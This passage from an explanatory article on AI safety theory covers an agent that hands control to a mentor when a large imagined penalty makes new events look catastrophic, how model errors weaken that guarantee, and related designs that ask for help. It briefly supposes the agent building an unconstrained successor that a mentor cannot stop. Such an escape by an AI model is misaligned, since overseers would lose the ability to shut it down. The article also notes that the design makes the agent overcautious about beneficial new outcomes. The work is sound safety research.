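The proof uses the ceiling. Describing an otherwise ordinary world where the reward is −L forever once the checking program detects E takes K + c bits, where c is a constant. When E first happens, the agent therefore assigns a permanent penalty a probability of at least 2^−(K + c). If this bound is at least 2/(L+1), the value after E is at most −1. The agent acts for itself only when some action has a value above −1, so it never picks the one that causes E. If a mentor causes E, the value falls immediately, so a mentor stays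 in charge and can shut the agent down.

At L = 999, the probability has to be at least 0.002, which allows a total of only 8 bits, including the constant. That is too few to describe a catastrophe in much detail. Allowing 100 bits requires an L of about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which raises the limit on hand-overs for safety to about 3.5 × 10³³ steps. Both theorems hold at that L, but a mentor could be in charge for any practical length of time without exceeding the limit.

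A larger L also makes the agent need more precedents. If L is 1,000 times the required size, mentors have to cause the event 36 times before the agent's own policy can cause it.

### What the design can't do

The agent isn't computable, because its beliefs cover every computable world. Cohen and Hutter's method of restricting the worlds to programs with time limits would fix this in principle, but Ebtekar and Cohen say the resulting algorithm is still very slow.

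The agent also avoids new outcomes equally, whether they are good or bad. If an excellent result takes more skill than any mentor has, no mentor will achieve it first, and a large L can keep the agent from achieving it. A more capable or adventurous mentor would help, but only if someone can establish that it is safe. Safety is hard to guarantee for any mentor, because each one takes over in a situation that other policies created, just as a careful driver who takes the wheel in the middle of a skid may still crash.

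Handing control to a mentor also cannot undo everything. The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

### When a learned model replaces the ideal one

A real agent would have to use a learned model of the world, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave experiments to future work. The only direct follow-up so far appears to be theoretical. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) asks whether, in episodes of fixed length, an agent with an approximate model would still hand over at the right times.

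A large L makes the ideal agent cautious, but it also magnifies the effect of the model's errors. Let b be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of outcomes, under any policy the agent considers. Returns range from −L to 1, so the agent's calculated value can be wrong by up to (L+1)b. At L = 999, an error of 0.001 can change the value by 1. The agent could then calculate −0.5 and carry on when the true value is −1.5 and it should turn to a mentor.

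Suwandi proposes raising the trigger by the largest possible error, from −1 to −1 + (L+1)b. The agent then never misses a hand-over that the ideal agent would make. But the trigger reaches 1, the highest possible value, when b = 2/(L+1). At L = 999, a model that may be off by 0.002 would always leave the mentor in charge. A probability of 0.002 is also what guarantees a hand-over in the ideal agent, so the model's error has to be smaller than the smallest probability of danger it is supposed to detect.

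Such accuracy is hardest to guarantee in unusual situations. To keep b at 0.001, even for a policy that acts as in the training data, the model's average prediction loss must be within about 0.000003 bits per episode of the ideal. In a situation that arises once in 1,000 training episodes, the same average loss allows an error of up to 0.03. With an error that large and the raised trigger, the mentor would always act in that situation, whether or not there was danger.

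A learned agent can hand over exactly when the ideal agent does and still be less safe. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely worlds and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and the second action does the reverse. Both actions are worth 0.5, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by taking the first. If the learned model overrates the second action even slightly, the learned agent takes the second. Neither agent hands over, but if a reward of 0 counts as failure and the first world is the real one, the ideal agent never fails and the learned one always does. The example doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which assumes ideal beliefs, but an approximate version would need its own guarantee for the actions between hand-overs.

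Other researchers make agents cautious in unfamiliar states without using an imagined penalty. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts on its own when its current state is close to one it has already asked a mentor about, and otherwise asks for help. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the mentor does. The designer doesn't have to choose L, but needs a distance measure that places dangerous states far from safe ones.

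*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor as well and lets the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. This works only if some inputs are familiar enough to provide a safe starting point. If every input is far from anything the agent knows, the agent has no safe way to learn when acting would be beneficial, and it can't make its average loss compared with the best policy shrink to zero.
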